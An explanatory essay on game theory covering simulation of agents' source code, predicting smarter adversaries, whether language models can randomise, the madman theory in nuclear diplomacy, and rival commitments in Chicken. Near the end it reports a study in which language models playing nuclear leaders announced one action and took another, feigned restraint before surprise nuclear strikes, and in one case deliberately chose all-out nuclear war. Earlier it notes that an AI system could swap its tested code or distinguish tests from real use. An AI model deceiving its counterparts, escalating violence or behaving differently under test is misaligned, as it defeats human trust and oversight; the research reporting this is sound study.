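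Now Bobble shares the source code, and for $7,000 Alice can have a programmer run the system in isolation and learn what it will do. She cannot do this every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bobble would always be honest, so she would do better to save the fee and trust it blindly, which would tempt Bobble to steal. In the equilibrium with simulation, Bobble steals 7 percent of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, whereas both would get nothing without simulation. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away without simulating, still exists.

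Alice would simulate just as often if the simulation fee were lower, because the frequency that keeps Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft doesn't depend on the fee. If the fee fell to $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would steal only 1 percent of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation that takes few resources allows an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games, simulation can harm both players. In one of their examples, two people consider founding a company together, but one of them would then lock the profits behind a four-letter password. If the other could predict the password, they would steal the money, so the two never start the company.

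Even in a trust game, Alice has to know that the code she tested is the code that will manage her money. Bobble could give her fake code to test or change the code afterwards. The method also fails if the system can distinguish a test from real use.

### Learning only the odds

A simulated player who can randomise privately is harder to predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers a simulator that learns the probabilities but not the result of the draw. Suppose Bob plays rock-paper-scissors against Alice by sending a robot, which she can analyse before she moves. If the robot chooses each move with probability one third, Alice learns only those probabilities and gains nothing. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots that each always play a different move, Alice learns which one he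 sent and wins.

Private randomness protects Bob in that game, but it makes him impossible to trust in other games. In the 2024 version of the trust game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, on which he will make $40,000. If his robot cooperates, they each gain $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Analysing the robot costs Alice $2,000.

Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could instead send one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, because Alice would still expect a profit of $18,800 and would lend him the money. By the same reasoning, he could lower the rate to 85 percent, where her expected profit of $2,000 just covers the cost of the analysis. But Alice has already paid that $2,000 by the time she reads the robot's odds, so she will lend as long as she expects any profit. Bob can therefore lower the rate to just above 100/120, or about 83.3 percent,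 where her expected profit is close to zero.

Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't pay $2,000 for an analysis that will leave her with nothing. Bob then has no reason to send a robot that cooperates even 83 percent of the time, and Alice walks away, as she would have without the option to simulate. If she could have foreseen the robot's actual move, Bob would have gained nothing by lowering its odds of cooperating, because she would have lent only when it was going to cooperate.

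Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, letting the simulator learn the odds never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. The trust game has this order of moves because Bob's choice matters only once Alice has lent him the money. The theorem also assumes that the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both.

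The proof relies on the simulated player's freedom to respond differently to different moves. The player can respond as harshly as possible to every move except the one it wants, which makes that move look attractive by comparison. It can then take so much of the gain that the simulator gets only what it could have guaranteed itself without cooperating. A simulator that expects no more than this won't give up any payoff to simulate.

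Alice does better if she can lend on safer terms and Bob's robot can't tell which terms she has chosen. The amounts are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob can again lower the robot's probability of cooperating, but not as far as before. If the robot cooperates less than 75/85 of the time (about 88.2 percent), Alice prefers partial trust to full trust, and Bob earns much less. At 88.2 percent, full trust is worth about $5,900 to Alice, so she can come out ahead even after paying $2,000 for an analysis.

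In the resulting equilibrium for these payoffs, Bob usually sends the robot that cooperates 88.2 percent of the time, but 8 percent of the time he sends one that always defects. Alice analyses the robot about 31 percent of the time and otherwise offers partial trust without analysing it. She averages about $3,400 and he about $17,200. Her safer option helps her because Bob has to leave her enough to make full trust the better choice.

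The password example also has a different outcome if Alice can learn only the odds. Bob can then protect the profits with a randomly chosen password, and the two can go into business. So a weaker form of foresight sometimes allows cooperation that a stronger form would prevent. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that determining whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

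### Advice for a player facing a smarter adversary

*Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025) offers advice from the weaker player's position. It considers an adversary that can easily predict everything a person will do, including how they will react to its attempts to predict them. The adversary can then treat the person like any other part of the environment and look for the action that produces the reaction it wants. The post calls this "diagonalizing" against somebody, a term borrowed from Georg Cantor's diagonal argument in set theory.

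In practice, an adversary has to gather information about a person, use it to run a model of them, and search for inputs that make the model behave as the adversary wants. The post recommends obstructing each step. People can remove hostile parties from their surroundings to limit what those parties learn about them. They can behave erratically, so that the adversary has to run its model many more times to get a useful answer. They can also ignore any source of information the adversary might control, which leaves the adversary fewer inputs to try.

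*Paranoia*, an earlier post by habryka, gives examples of people blinding themselves in this way. Buyers stop looking for used cars once too many on offer are defective, and a general who suspects that the enemy has turned his spies ignores their reports. American courts keep much evidence from juries for fear that lawyers will use it to mislead them. The post concedes that such behaviour can look insane from the outside and is far from optimal, but argues that it becomes more tempting the smarter the opponent is.

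This is sensible advice for contests like matching pennies, and habryka admits that the model leaves out shared interests and friendly third parties such as auditors. Only part of the advice applies to Chicken and the demand game. Blindness can still protect the weaker player from threats, but erratic behaviour mostly hurts, because the predictor concedes only to a demand it considers likely enough.

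According to habryka, the best a person can do against an adversary that predicts perfectly is to assume it will play optimally against them and limit the damage. If that means preparing for the most harmful reply, it's poor advice for Chicken. Going straight could bring 0 and swerving brings at least 2, so a cautious driver swerves and gets 2. A driver who realises that the predictor also wants to avoid a crash goes straight and gets 4.

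*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) describes a similar drawback in simulated agents that differ in how many steps they reason about what others are thinking. Deep reasoning that suits the situation lets agents deceive others and be reasonably sceptical themselves, but too much caution in the wrong setting can lead them to believe falsely that others mean harm.

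### Who can really randomise

A player who ought to randomise may not be able to. A commenter on *Paranoia* warns that people who do whatever feels random are following fixed ideas about what randomness looks like, and that a smarter opponent may spot the pattern and predict them better than they can predict themselves. habryka replied that outside a few narrow areas of computer security, people can practically always find enough real randomness to use. Both can be right, because people may have a source of real randomness, such as a coin, and not think to use it.

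According to a comment on *more on predicting agents*, a program without true randomness can use computing power to generate pseudorandom numbers that its opponents would find hard to compute. This protects it from a rival with similar resources. It doesn't protect the weaker player, who needs the protection, from a predictor with far more computing power.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) summarises economists' findings on how people randomise. In laboratory games that call for randomising, the average across all players is often close to the equilibrium odds, even though individual players depart from them. An opponent who could predict each individual could therefore still exploit them. Professional tennis players and footballers taking penalties, who play such games repeatedly for high stakes, come closer to the equilibrium.

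People also tend to choose the wrong odds when their own payoffs are lopsided. Foster uses a version of matching pennies that Goeree and Holt tested on human subjects in 2001. In one form of it, with Row's prize first in each cell, the prizes in dollars are these:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

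Row's equilibrium odds must make Column indifferent between Left and Right, so they depend only on Column's prizes, and Row should play Top half the time. Row's $80 prize changes Column's odds instead, and Column should play Left only one time in eight. But the prize is hard to resist, and 96 percent of Goeree and Holt's subjects chose Top. A Column player who expected this would always play Right and average $19.60 instead of $15. Row would then average $10.40, but could have averaged at least $15 by mixing evenly.

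Language models do badly at such games, even though they produce text by drawing at random from a distribution over possible next words. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability of a "1" was 49 percent, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked for 45 percent, answered "1" in 2 of 100 trials, and raising the setting that controls how randomly it samples made almost no difference.

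When the models gave two answers in a row, they seemed to use the second to correct the first. With a target of 49 percent, the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1", so an opponent could predict both. In longer runs the totals came closer to the target but varied too little from run to run. The models could also work out the right odds in a version of matching pennies and still fail to follow them.

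*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates the decision to randomise from the ability to do it, using a game based on an old Chinese story about a horse race. Weaker models played predictably whatever their instructions. Stronger models randomised more, especially when the prompt told them that uniform random play was the equilibrium. Against weak opponents, the stronger models stopped randomising and exploited the opponent's patterns, which is reasonable as long as the opponent isn't setting a trap.

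Foster tested six newer models, three of them commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). When they reasoned before answering, the six chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies in the game with the $80 prize, almost exactly as people had. In the version where Row's large prize was $20, their average was close to half, but this was because they nearly always picked whichever option the prompt listed first, and Foster had varied the order. One of them, Gemma 4, did so in all 1,440 replies, so an opponent who could read the prompt would have known its move in advance.

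Foster also gave the models a tool that returned a random number, and with it they followed prescribed odds closely. Without the tool, none of them could do so reliably, even when shown a record of their earlier choices. But most remained exploitable in the game even with the tool, because they still had to work out which odds to use.

The odds for the policy of refusing unfair demands at random are already worked out, so a model would need only a random number to carry it out. Without one, a model that behaved like those in Yang and Zhang's experiment would accept nearly all demands for $9 when told to accept 55 percent of them, and a human who knew this would keep demanding $9.

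## The madman theory and its record

A player who can't commit to refusing bad terms may still get better ones if the other side doubts their rationality. In the game of Chicken, a driver who looks drunk or enraged seems capable of going straight whatever happens, so the other driver has reason to swerve. In international politics, the madman theory holds that leaders who seem irrational can credibly make threats that nobody would believe from a rational leader.

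### Where the theory comes from

Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it is sometimes very wise to pretend to be mad. The modern theory grew out of a problem in nuclear strategy. Once two countries can destroy each other, starting a nuclear war would be suicidal, so an opponent can easily dismiss a threat to do it.

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, took up the problem in 1959 in a series of public lectures in Boston. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a reprint of one of them, describes a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept or punish. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, which makes threats hard to believe. Ellsberg lists four remedies. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably or put up a forfeit, as Schelling's house buyer does with his bet. They can also make the victim unsure what would be rational,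 or appear irrational, as Ellsberg says Hitler did by actually being irrational.

Ellsberg's lecture series also included "The Political Uses of Madness", which is listed in *Decision Theory*, a list of his papers. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *"Madman Theory" in War*, the lecture dealt with how Hitler strategically used the perception that he was irrational, and what this would mean in the thermonuclear age. Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, argued in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that it might help to "look a little crazy" to get an adversary to stand down.

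The name "madman theory" comes from Richard Nixon, according to his chief of staff H. R. Haldeman in *The Ends of Power* (1978). Nixon told Haldeman he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. His staff would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected Ho Chi Minh to be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. The historian Jeffrey Kimball thinks Nixon took the idea from watching Eisenhower handle the Korean War rather than from the strategists.

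### Three reasons to give way

An opponent might give way to a reckless threat for three reasons, which people who discuss the theory often run together.

In one version of the madman theory, the person making the threat has extreme preferences. A leader may be rational but care little about casualties, or hate backing down so much that war seems better. Suppose a driver in Chicken values a crash at 2.5 instead of 0. Going straight is then this driver's best response to either move, so an opponent who knows the driver's preferences will swerve.

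Another is that the person seems unable to calculate. Someone who ignores consequences may carry out a threat that would ruin them, but for the same reason may not stop when the opponent complies. In Chicken this doesn't matter much. If a driver goes straight half the time whatever the opponent does, the opponent averages 2.5 by swerving and 2 by going straight, and so swerves. But people who give up something they value in exchange for restraint need to believe that the other side will hold back if they do. By Myerson's measure, a threat has no deterrent effect if the person making it is equally likely to attack either way.

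The remaining reason is that even a sane leader whose motives everyone understands can create a danger that neither side fully controls. The opponent then gives way to reduce the danger.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

This third mechanism comes from Schelling, who thinks it is usually a mistake to keep an enemy guessing about one's own motives. A leader who says that he may retaliate admits that he can still choose not to. An enemy who suspects that he would rather not retaliate will then test him, and if he does nothing, he confirms the suspicion. Uncertainty works better when the outcome depends partly on accidents, misunderstandings or subordinates.

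In one of his examples, two people are in a boat, and one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows. The other has no reason to believe this. But if the first person starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the threat becomes more impressive, because the danger is already there and rowing will end it. The ideal device for such a threat would be a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner can't switch it off until the enemy complies, so the enemy doesn't have to believe that the owner would ever choose war.

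Schelling describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. Nobody on it can be sure how great the risk of slipping is. Brinkmanship means going far enough down the slope to be in real danger of falling and dragging the adversary along.

He also works out how large the risk has to be. Suppose the opponent gets 0 for complying, 1 for defying a threat that isn't carried out, and −*X* for defying one that is. The opponent complies if the probability that the threat will be carried out is above 1/(1 + *X*). In Chicken, suppose the opponent expects that swerving will be met with a swerve. Going straight instead gains the opponent 1 if the other driver still swerves and loses 3 if they crash, so *X* is 3 and the threshold is one quarter, the same as for a predictor that refuses at random. The two methods differ in who is responsible for the crash, because a predictor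 that refuses at random has to carry out the refusal itself, while the owner of the box only has to leave it running.

Although a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, there are two reasons to keep the risk small. The threat may fail, or the disaster may happen before the other person has had time to comply. A driver who wants an armed hitchhiker to throw his gun out of the window can press the accelerator to the floor, but they may crash before the hitchhiker has understood the threat. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at exactly sixty, the driver would have no usable threat, because no speed would create a risk that was real but small enough to accept.

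The danger also grows with time. At a risk of 1 percent a week, an example from the book, the chance of disaster reaches about 10 percent after ten weeks and 41 percent after a year. But such a threat doesn't lose its force when nothing happens, whereas an ordinary bluff may stop working the first time somebody calls it. An enemy who ignores the threat and survives has little reason to think the risk was smaller than it seemed, just as somebody who survives a round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is safe.

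Making an opponent act is harder than deterring them from acting. A driver who parks across a road leaves other drivers to decide whether to collide, but a driver who wants a parked car moved has to drive at it and somehow make it impossible to stop. Threats meant to force action often have to start hurting both sides before the opponent complies.

RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, notes that the strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If leaders control events better than this assumes, or if the adversary believes they do, the strategy lacks the element of chance it relies on.

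### How much doubt is enough

Feigned madness works by changing the opponent's beliefs. In ordinary Chicken, where neither driver can foresee the other's move, suppose the opponent expects a sane driver to swerve and a mad one to go straight regardless. The opponent should swerve if the probability of facing a madman is above one third, the same threshold as for a predictor that doubts its forecast. An opponent who thinks the driver is probably sane may therefore still swerve.

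If each driver loses 10 in a crash, the threshold falls to 1/13. Less doubt is needed to make others careful when the disaster would be worse, which may be why the theory has attracted leaders with nuclear weapons.

A predictor needs a stronger reputation for madness than an ordinary driver does. An opponent who swerves gets 3 if a sane ordinary driver also swerves, but only 2 against a sane predictor, who would foresee the swerve and go straight. Because swerving brings less against a predictor, it takes a higher perceived chance of madness to deter the opponent from going straight.

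| Payoff in a crash | Belief in madness needed if the sane driver would swerve | Belief in madness needed if the sane driver foresees the opponent's move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| −10 | 1/13 | 1/7 |

If the human believed a predictor's promise to swerve whenever it foresaw a swerve, the threshold would return to one third. In the demand game, a mad predictor might be one that writes 5 whatever it foresees. A human who writes 9 gets $9 against a sane predictor and nothing against a mad one, so writing 5 is better if the chance of madness is above 4/9.

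### How a sane player profits

Even a very small suspicion of madness can greatly help a player who meets many opponents. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by Kreps and Wilson and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Milgrom and Roberts both showed this in 1982.

A chain store faces a possible rival in each of several towns. A price war would cost the chain more than sharing the market, but it might still fight in the first towns to frighten off rivals in the later ones. In the last town it has nobody left to frighten, so it will share. The rival in the second-last town can predict this, and so knows that the chain would gain nothing by fighting there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. But the argument fails if rivals think there is even a slight chance that the owner fights for pleasure. A sane owner then has reason to fight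 early on, because sharing even once would reveal that he is sane. Rivals who understand this stay away until the last few towns.

In Chicken, a reputation for madness can grow quickly. Suppose a sane driver goes straight against each of a long series of opponents, who can all see the results of earlier games and initially think there is a 1 percent chance that the driver is mad. An opponent goes straight only if it thinks the chance that the driver will go straight is at most one third. A mad driver always goes straight, so by Bayes' rule each crash at least triples the probability of madness, from 1 percent to at least 3, then 9, 27 and 81. After at most four crashes, every later opponent swerves. Fudenberg and Levine used a similar argument in 1989 to show how much a patient player can gain from its reputation.

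Each crash leaves the driver 2 worse off than swerving would, and each later win leaves them 2 better off. Imitating a madman therefore leaves the driver better off overall if there are more than eight games, even in the worst case. But the driver must never swerve in public, because one swerve proves that they are not someone who always goes straight.

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) let both sides have such a reputation. Two people bargain, and each may be someone who never lowers their demand. A sane bargainer pretends to be stubborn for a while and gives in at some point. The one who seems more likely to be stubborn has the advantage. Suppose the two are alike except that the first has a 5 percent chance of being stubborn and the second a 1 percent chance. In the model, the second then has an 80 percent chance of giving in immediately. Otherwise, both hold out, and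 the delay wastes part of what they are dividing.

### Pretending in front of a predictor

In these models, opponents judge a player by its past behaviour. A perfect predictor foresees what the player will do, so it doesn't have to guess whether the player is mad.

Pretending to be mad does not help the predicted player in that case. If the predictor always makes the best response, a calm driver who is going to go straight already gets 4. If the predictor has a policy of refusing bad terms, it foresees whether a human who shouts and throws things will end up writing 9 or 5. A predictor that makes exceptions for people it cannot influence would not make one for someone who is only pretending.

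A real disposition does pass the test, but it helps only against predictors that give in to it, and its owner can't drop it when they meet one that doesn't. If the predictor refuses demands for 9 often enough, someone who truly can't write anything else does no better than someone who asks for 5.

Schelling's box also works against a predictor that can read its owner's mind. The predictor learns that the owner doesn't want a war, but this was never in doubt. It also learns that the box is real, which makes the threat more convincing. However, the spin has to be private randomness, which the predictor can't foresee. If it could foresee each day's result, it would defy the owner whenever the wheel was going to stop at a harmless number. With private randomness, the owner faces the same risk as the predictor for as long as the box is running, and some boxes will go off.

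If the predictor feigns madness instead, the act might work, because the human can't look inside it. But the predictor would have to convince the human that there is about an even chance it is mad, which would be hard for a player known for foreseeing everything and calculating the best reply.

### The nuclear alert of October 1969

In October 1969 the Nixon administration put American forces around the world on alert without telling the public. The operation ended with three days of flights close to the Soviet border by eighteen B-52 bombers, which were carrying thermonuclear weapons. On one account, the administration wanted to convince the Soviet Union that Nixon was a madman, so that it would help end the war in Vietnam.

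Sagan and Suri (2003), who studied the episode in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, consider the strategy ineffective and dangerous. They think the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev did not understand what Nixon was trying to communicate, and that the extra movements of American forces raised the chance of an accident. The purpose of the alert is uncertain. The State Department's published history mentions another explanation, that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China.

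Nixon had thus created the kind of risk that Schelling describes, but such a risk is useful only if the other side knows how to end it. In the boat, the other person knows that rowing will stop the rocking. If Brezhnev did not know what the bombers were for, he could not know which concession would make Nixon recall them. Both countries bore the risk of an accident, and the war went on for years.

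### Threats that nobody believed

Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, reviewed the historical record, including Donald Trump's first term, and concluded that madman tactics typically fail to strengthen deterrence or gain bargaining leverage. Some targets miss the message, as Brezhnev seems to have done, and others don't believe it. Still others believe the leader is mad but resist anyway, because they expect no restraint in return for giving in.

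Disbelief was also part of Nixon's problem. The political scientist Roseanne McManus, interviewed in 2026 for Chakraborty's *Is Trump practising the madman theory?*, said that Nixon did not act mad consistently enough for others to believe it. The Soviets thought he was sane and considered him their favourite American president to work with. The reputation models would predict this disbelief, since a single sensible act can reveal that the player is pretending.

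Vladimir Putin acquired a madman image by invading Ukraine, and McManus thinks he tried to convince the West that he was indifferent to the costs of using nuclear weapons. The image faded somewhat when the war went badly and he still did not use them. To see how this can happen, suppose others put the chance that a leader is mad at one third and think a madman would carry out his threat on half of all occasions. If he lets one occasion pass, the chance that he is mad falls to one fifth, and after a second it falls to one ninth.

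McManus argues that Trump has made the strategy harder to use by saying openly that he relies on it. People who hear that a leader is acting mad on purpose have less reason to think he is mad. But she also thinks he has cultivated more of a madman image than most other leaders, through inconsistent statements about his aims and threats so extreme that they bring a backlash at home and abroad. By January 2026, according to *Rebirth of the madman theory?* (2026), the White House and others seemed to regard erratic behaviour as a strategic asset.

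Fair Observer's *Is Trump Just Pretending to Be Mad?* (2026) reports the journalist Janan Ganesh's objection that an extreme threat lacks credibility and would be catastrophic to carry out. The objection is strong against a leader who threatens to cause a catastrophe deliberately, and much weaker against one who creates a small risk of it. Most leaders who have tried to look mad have made the first kind of threat.

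### Threats that people believed and resisted

A leader can also fail when opponents believe he is mad. American policymakers accepted Nikita Khrushchev's madman image to some degree, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said Khrushchev could be expected to commit irrational acts. Yet McManus (2025), in *The Limits of Madman Theory*, counts him among the prominent "madmen" who failed to win their disputes, along with Nixon, Saddam Hussein, Muammar Gaddafi and Trump. She says the two main difficulties are convincing others that the madness is genuine and assuring them that they will not be punished if they yield.

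The second difficulty is partly built into the strategy, because the more convincingly a leader shows that nothing restrains him, the less reason others have to trust his promises. Jonathan Stevenson compared Nixon and Trump in the *New York Times* in 2017. Nixon tried to look like someone who had been pushed too far and would become reasonable again if the other side gave in. Stevenson thought North Korea would not expect this of Trump, because he routinely made threats.

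Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" and ordered new plans for a bombing campaign, but according to The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman*, the confrontation ended without progress on the country's nuclear weapons. In 2026 he threatened to destroy Iranian civilisation, then agreed to a ceasefire. Chakraborty reports that Iran remained defiant.

In August 2026 Canada walked out of trade talks with the United States and announced retaliatory tariffs, although this would probably hurt its own economy. Zeitzoff (2026), in *It's a Mad World*, finds the decision understandable. Trump had repeatedly belittled Canada and called for annexing it, and his demands ranged from the trucking industry to the status of the French language. Canada's leaders had little reason to think that one concession would be the last. A player in that position may prefer to accept conflict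 early, as Myerson says of adversaries who expect each concession to bring new demands.

Some threats failed even though they were meant. In October 1998 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević asked the American envoy Richard Holbrooke whether the United States was crazy enough to bomb his country over Kosovo. Holbrooke replied that it was "just crazy enough to do it". A few months later American aircraft were bombing Belgrade. We can't tell from the exchange whether Milošević disbelieved the answer or thought that giving in would be worse.

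### When seeming mad may help

Defenders of the theory can point to some apparent successes. Some people credit Trump's threats against Turkey's economy with the release of the American pastor Andrew Brunson in 2018. During trade talks in 2017, Trump told his negotiators to warn South Korea that "this crazy guy will pull out of the deal" if it made no concessions. Nixon had planned to use his adviser Henry Kissinger in the same way, and Fair Observer describes how Kissinger could imply that the president might take extreme measures whatever anyone advised. This has an advantage over a leader shouting threats in person, because a calm representative can deliver the threat clearly and also be believed when he says what would satisfy the leader.

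Ganesh's larger claim is that Trump is the only American president elected this century under whom Russia has not invaded another country. Russia attacked Georgia under George W. Bush, Crimea under Barack Obama and the whole of Ukraine under Joe Biden. This is very weak evidence. By April 2026 Trump had been president for about five of the 25 years since Bush took office. If the three invasions had been scattered at random over those 25 years, there would have been an even chance that none fell in Trump's years.

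More systematic studies suggest that the kind of madness matters. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, distinguishes leaders who seem to have extreme preferences from those who seem not to weigh consequences at all, and madness about one issue from madness as a general character trait. She argues from the careers of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi that the most useful reputation is for extreme preferences about a particular issue. If a leader would risk war over one province but is reasonable about everything else, others can believe both that he will fight for the province and that he will stop once he has it. If he seems mad about everything, they can believe his threat to fight but not his promise to stop.

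Case studies of four famous leaders can't show how common such successes are. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), McManus therefore used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness, and tested statistically how they fared. The reputation made it harder for leaders to deter challenges in general. It sometimes hurt them in crises too, but could help under certain conditions. This result is more informative than a list of failures because it also covers the challenges that a frightening leader might have prevented. But it doesn't fully separate cause from effect. Leaders may act madly because they are weak or isolated, and such leaders would face more challenges anyway.

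Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which leader seems mad. Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* and concluded that earlier research had underestimated the international benefits of seeming mad. Perceived madness gave leaders a limited advantage in bargaining with foreign adversaries. It also did them significant political harm at home, which could cancel the advantage, since a leader who loses domestic support may find it harder to carry out threats. Surveys can show that people find a mad leader's threats more believable, but not what a government would do if its survival were at risk.

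The experiments and the historical cases can be reconciled. In a survey, the researcher tells people that the leader seems mad, whereas Nixon had to convey it himself, through rumours and secret alerts, to a government that already knew him. Chakraborty suggests that the theory seemed to work in the past because information was scarce or tightly controlled, which would make it easier to keep up the act. Kim Jong Un may be the exception among current leaders. McManus considers his reputation for madness probably the strongest of any leader she was asked about, and he earned it partly by having his uncle and brother killed in dramatic ways. A reputation built on such acts is hard to fake, but few leaders could or would commit them.

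### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Historians can rarely compare what leaders said in public with what they privately intended. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, could make that comparison by having three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

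On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other's current move. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

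Gemini played the madman, swinging between restraint and extreme aggression. It was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did on the fourth turn of one game. It also referred to the "rationality of irrationality". In its private reasoning it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait."

| Model | Actions that matched the announcement | Opponents' ratings of "highly credible" | Opponents' ratings of "not credible" | Wins and losses against other models |
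|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 51% | 8% | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 52% | 9% | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% | 4–8 |

Opponents did come to see Gemini as unpredictable, but it won the fewest games. This is only weak evidence against the strategy, because a player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer out of twelve about one time in five. Gemini was also worse than the others at forecasting its opponents' moves, which may have lost it games regardless of its reputation. Part of that reputation may have come from the scenario, since Payne gave one of the two states a leader who liked taking risks, and GPT-5.2 cited its opponent's leadership profile when it called Gemini erratic.

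The games were also a poor setting for any strategy that relies on frightening opponents into concessions, because no model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and 86 percent of games ended in a knockout. Human leaders do sometimes yield, so the result may be better evidence about these models than about the theory.

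Claude did better with a more selective approach. When little was at stake, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Once nuclear weapons were involved, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 mistook this deliberate strategy for incompetence, writing that Claude either could not foresee how others would read its choices or could not control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 lost that game decisively.

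The most destructive surprises came from the model with a reputation for restraint. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign that an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just forecast that GPT-5.2 would stop at conventional weapons. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. Ellsberg observed a similar pattern in governments, which he called the "desperate proposal pattern", where leaders who face a loss gamble against worse and worse odds to avoid it.

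GPT-5.2 won those games by destroying opponents who had not expected it to strike. A leader who plays the madman to win concessions instead needs the other side to see the danger in time to give way. In both games the danger was real, including the danger of an accident, but GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint had hidden it from its opponents.

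## When both sides can commit

Refusals, threats and feigned madness help a player only if the opponent can still give way. When both players can use these remedies, each may be counting on the other to give way. Much of the disagreement over the demand game and Chicken is about whether a remedy that works for one player still works when both can use it.

### A chance to commit before Chicken

Take two drivers who cannot foresee each other's moves. Shortly before the game, each either commits to going straight or waits, without knowing what the other is doing. Both then see the result. A driver who waited swerves if the other has committed. If both waited, they play the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, which is worth 8/3 to each. With the first driver's payoff first in each cell, the payoffs are these:

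| | Second driver commits | Second driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| First driver commits | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| First driver waits | 2, 4 | 8/3, 8/3 |

This is another game of Chicken, in which the drivers get slightly less than before if both hold back. If only one driver could commit, that driver would do so and get 4. When both can, the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each commits with probability *c*. Committing gives an average payoff of 4(1 − *c*), and waiting gives 2*c* + (8/3)(1 − *c*). These are equal when *c* = 0.4, and each driver then gets 2.4 on average.

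Both drivers commit and crash in 16 percent of games. In another 36 percent both wait, and one in nine of those games ends in a crash, which adds 4 percent of all games. The option to commit therefore raises the risk of a crash from 11 to 20 percent and lowers each driver's average payoff from 2.67 to 2.4. Neither driver would give up the option alone, though, because a driver who can't commit gets only 2 against one who can.

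Earlier opportunities to commit make things worse. Suppose the drivers could also commit an hour before, and an hour before that, and could always see afterwards whether the other had committed. Every outcome except a crash gives them a combined payoff of 6, so each driver's average payoff is 3 times the probability of avoiding a crash.

| Chances to commit before the game | Probability that each driver commits at the earliest one | Total risk of a crash | Each driver's average |
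|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11% | 2.67 |
| One | 40% | 20% | 2.40 |
| Two | 44% | 26% | 2.22 |
| Three | 47% | 29% | 2.12 |
| Very many | 50% | 33% | 2.00 |

With very many opportunities, each driver averages only 2, which either could have guaranteed by always swerving.

In other equilibria, one driver commits, the other waits and nobody crashes. Two equal drivers have no obvious way to choose who commits, but a known difference between them can settle it. If everybody knows that one driver cannot see the other's commitments, the driver who can see has good reason to wait. In the demand game, the human is the one who cannot see, which gives the human an advantage over the predictor.

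### Rival commitments in economics

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. If buyer and seller know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If they bargain by letter, an offer binds its writer on signing but reaches the other side days later. Two letters can therefore cross in the post, one committing the buyer to $16,000 and the other committing the seller to $19,000, leaving no sale. Before signing, each has to consider that the other may already have signed.

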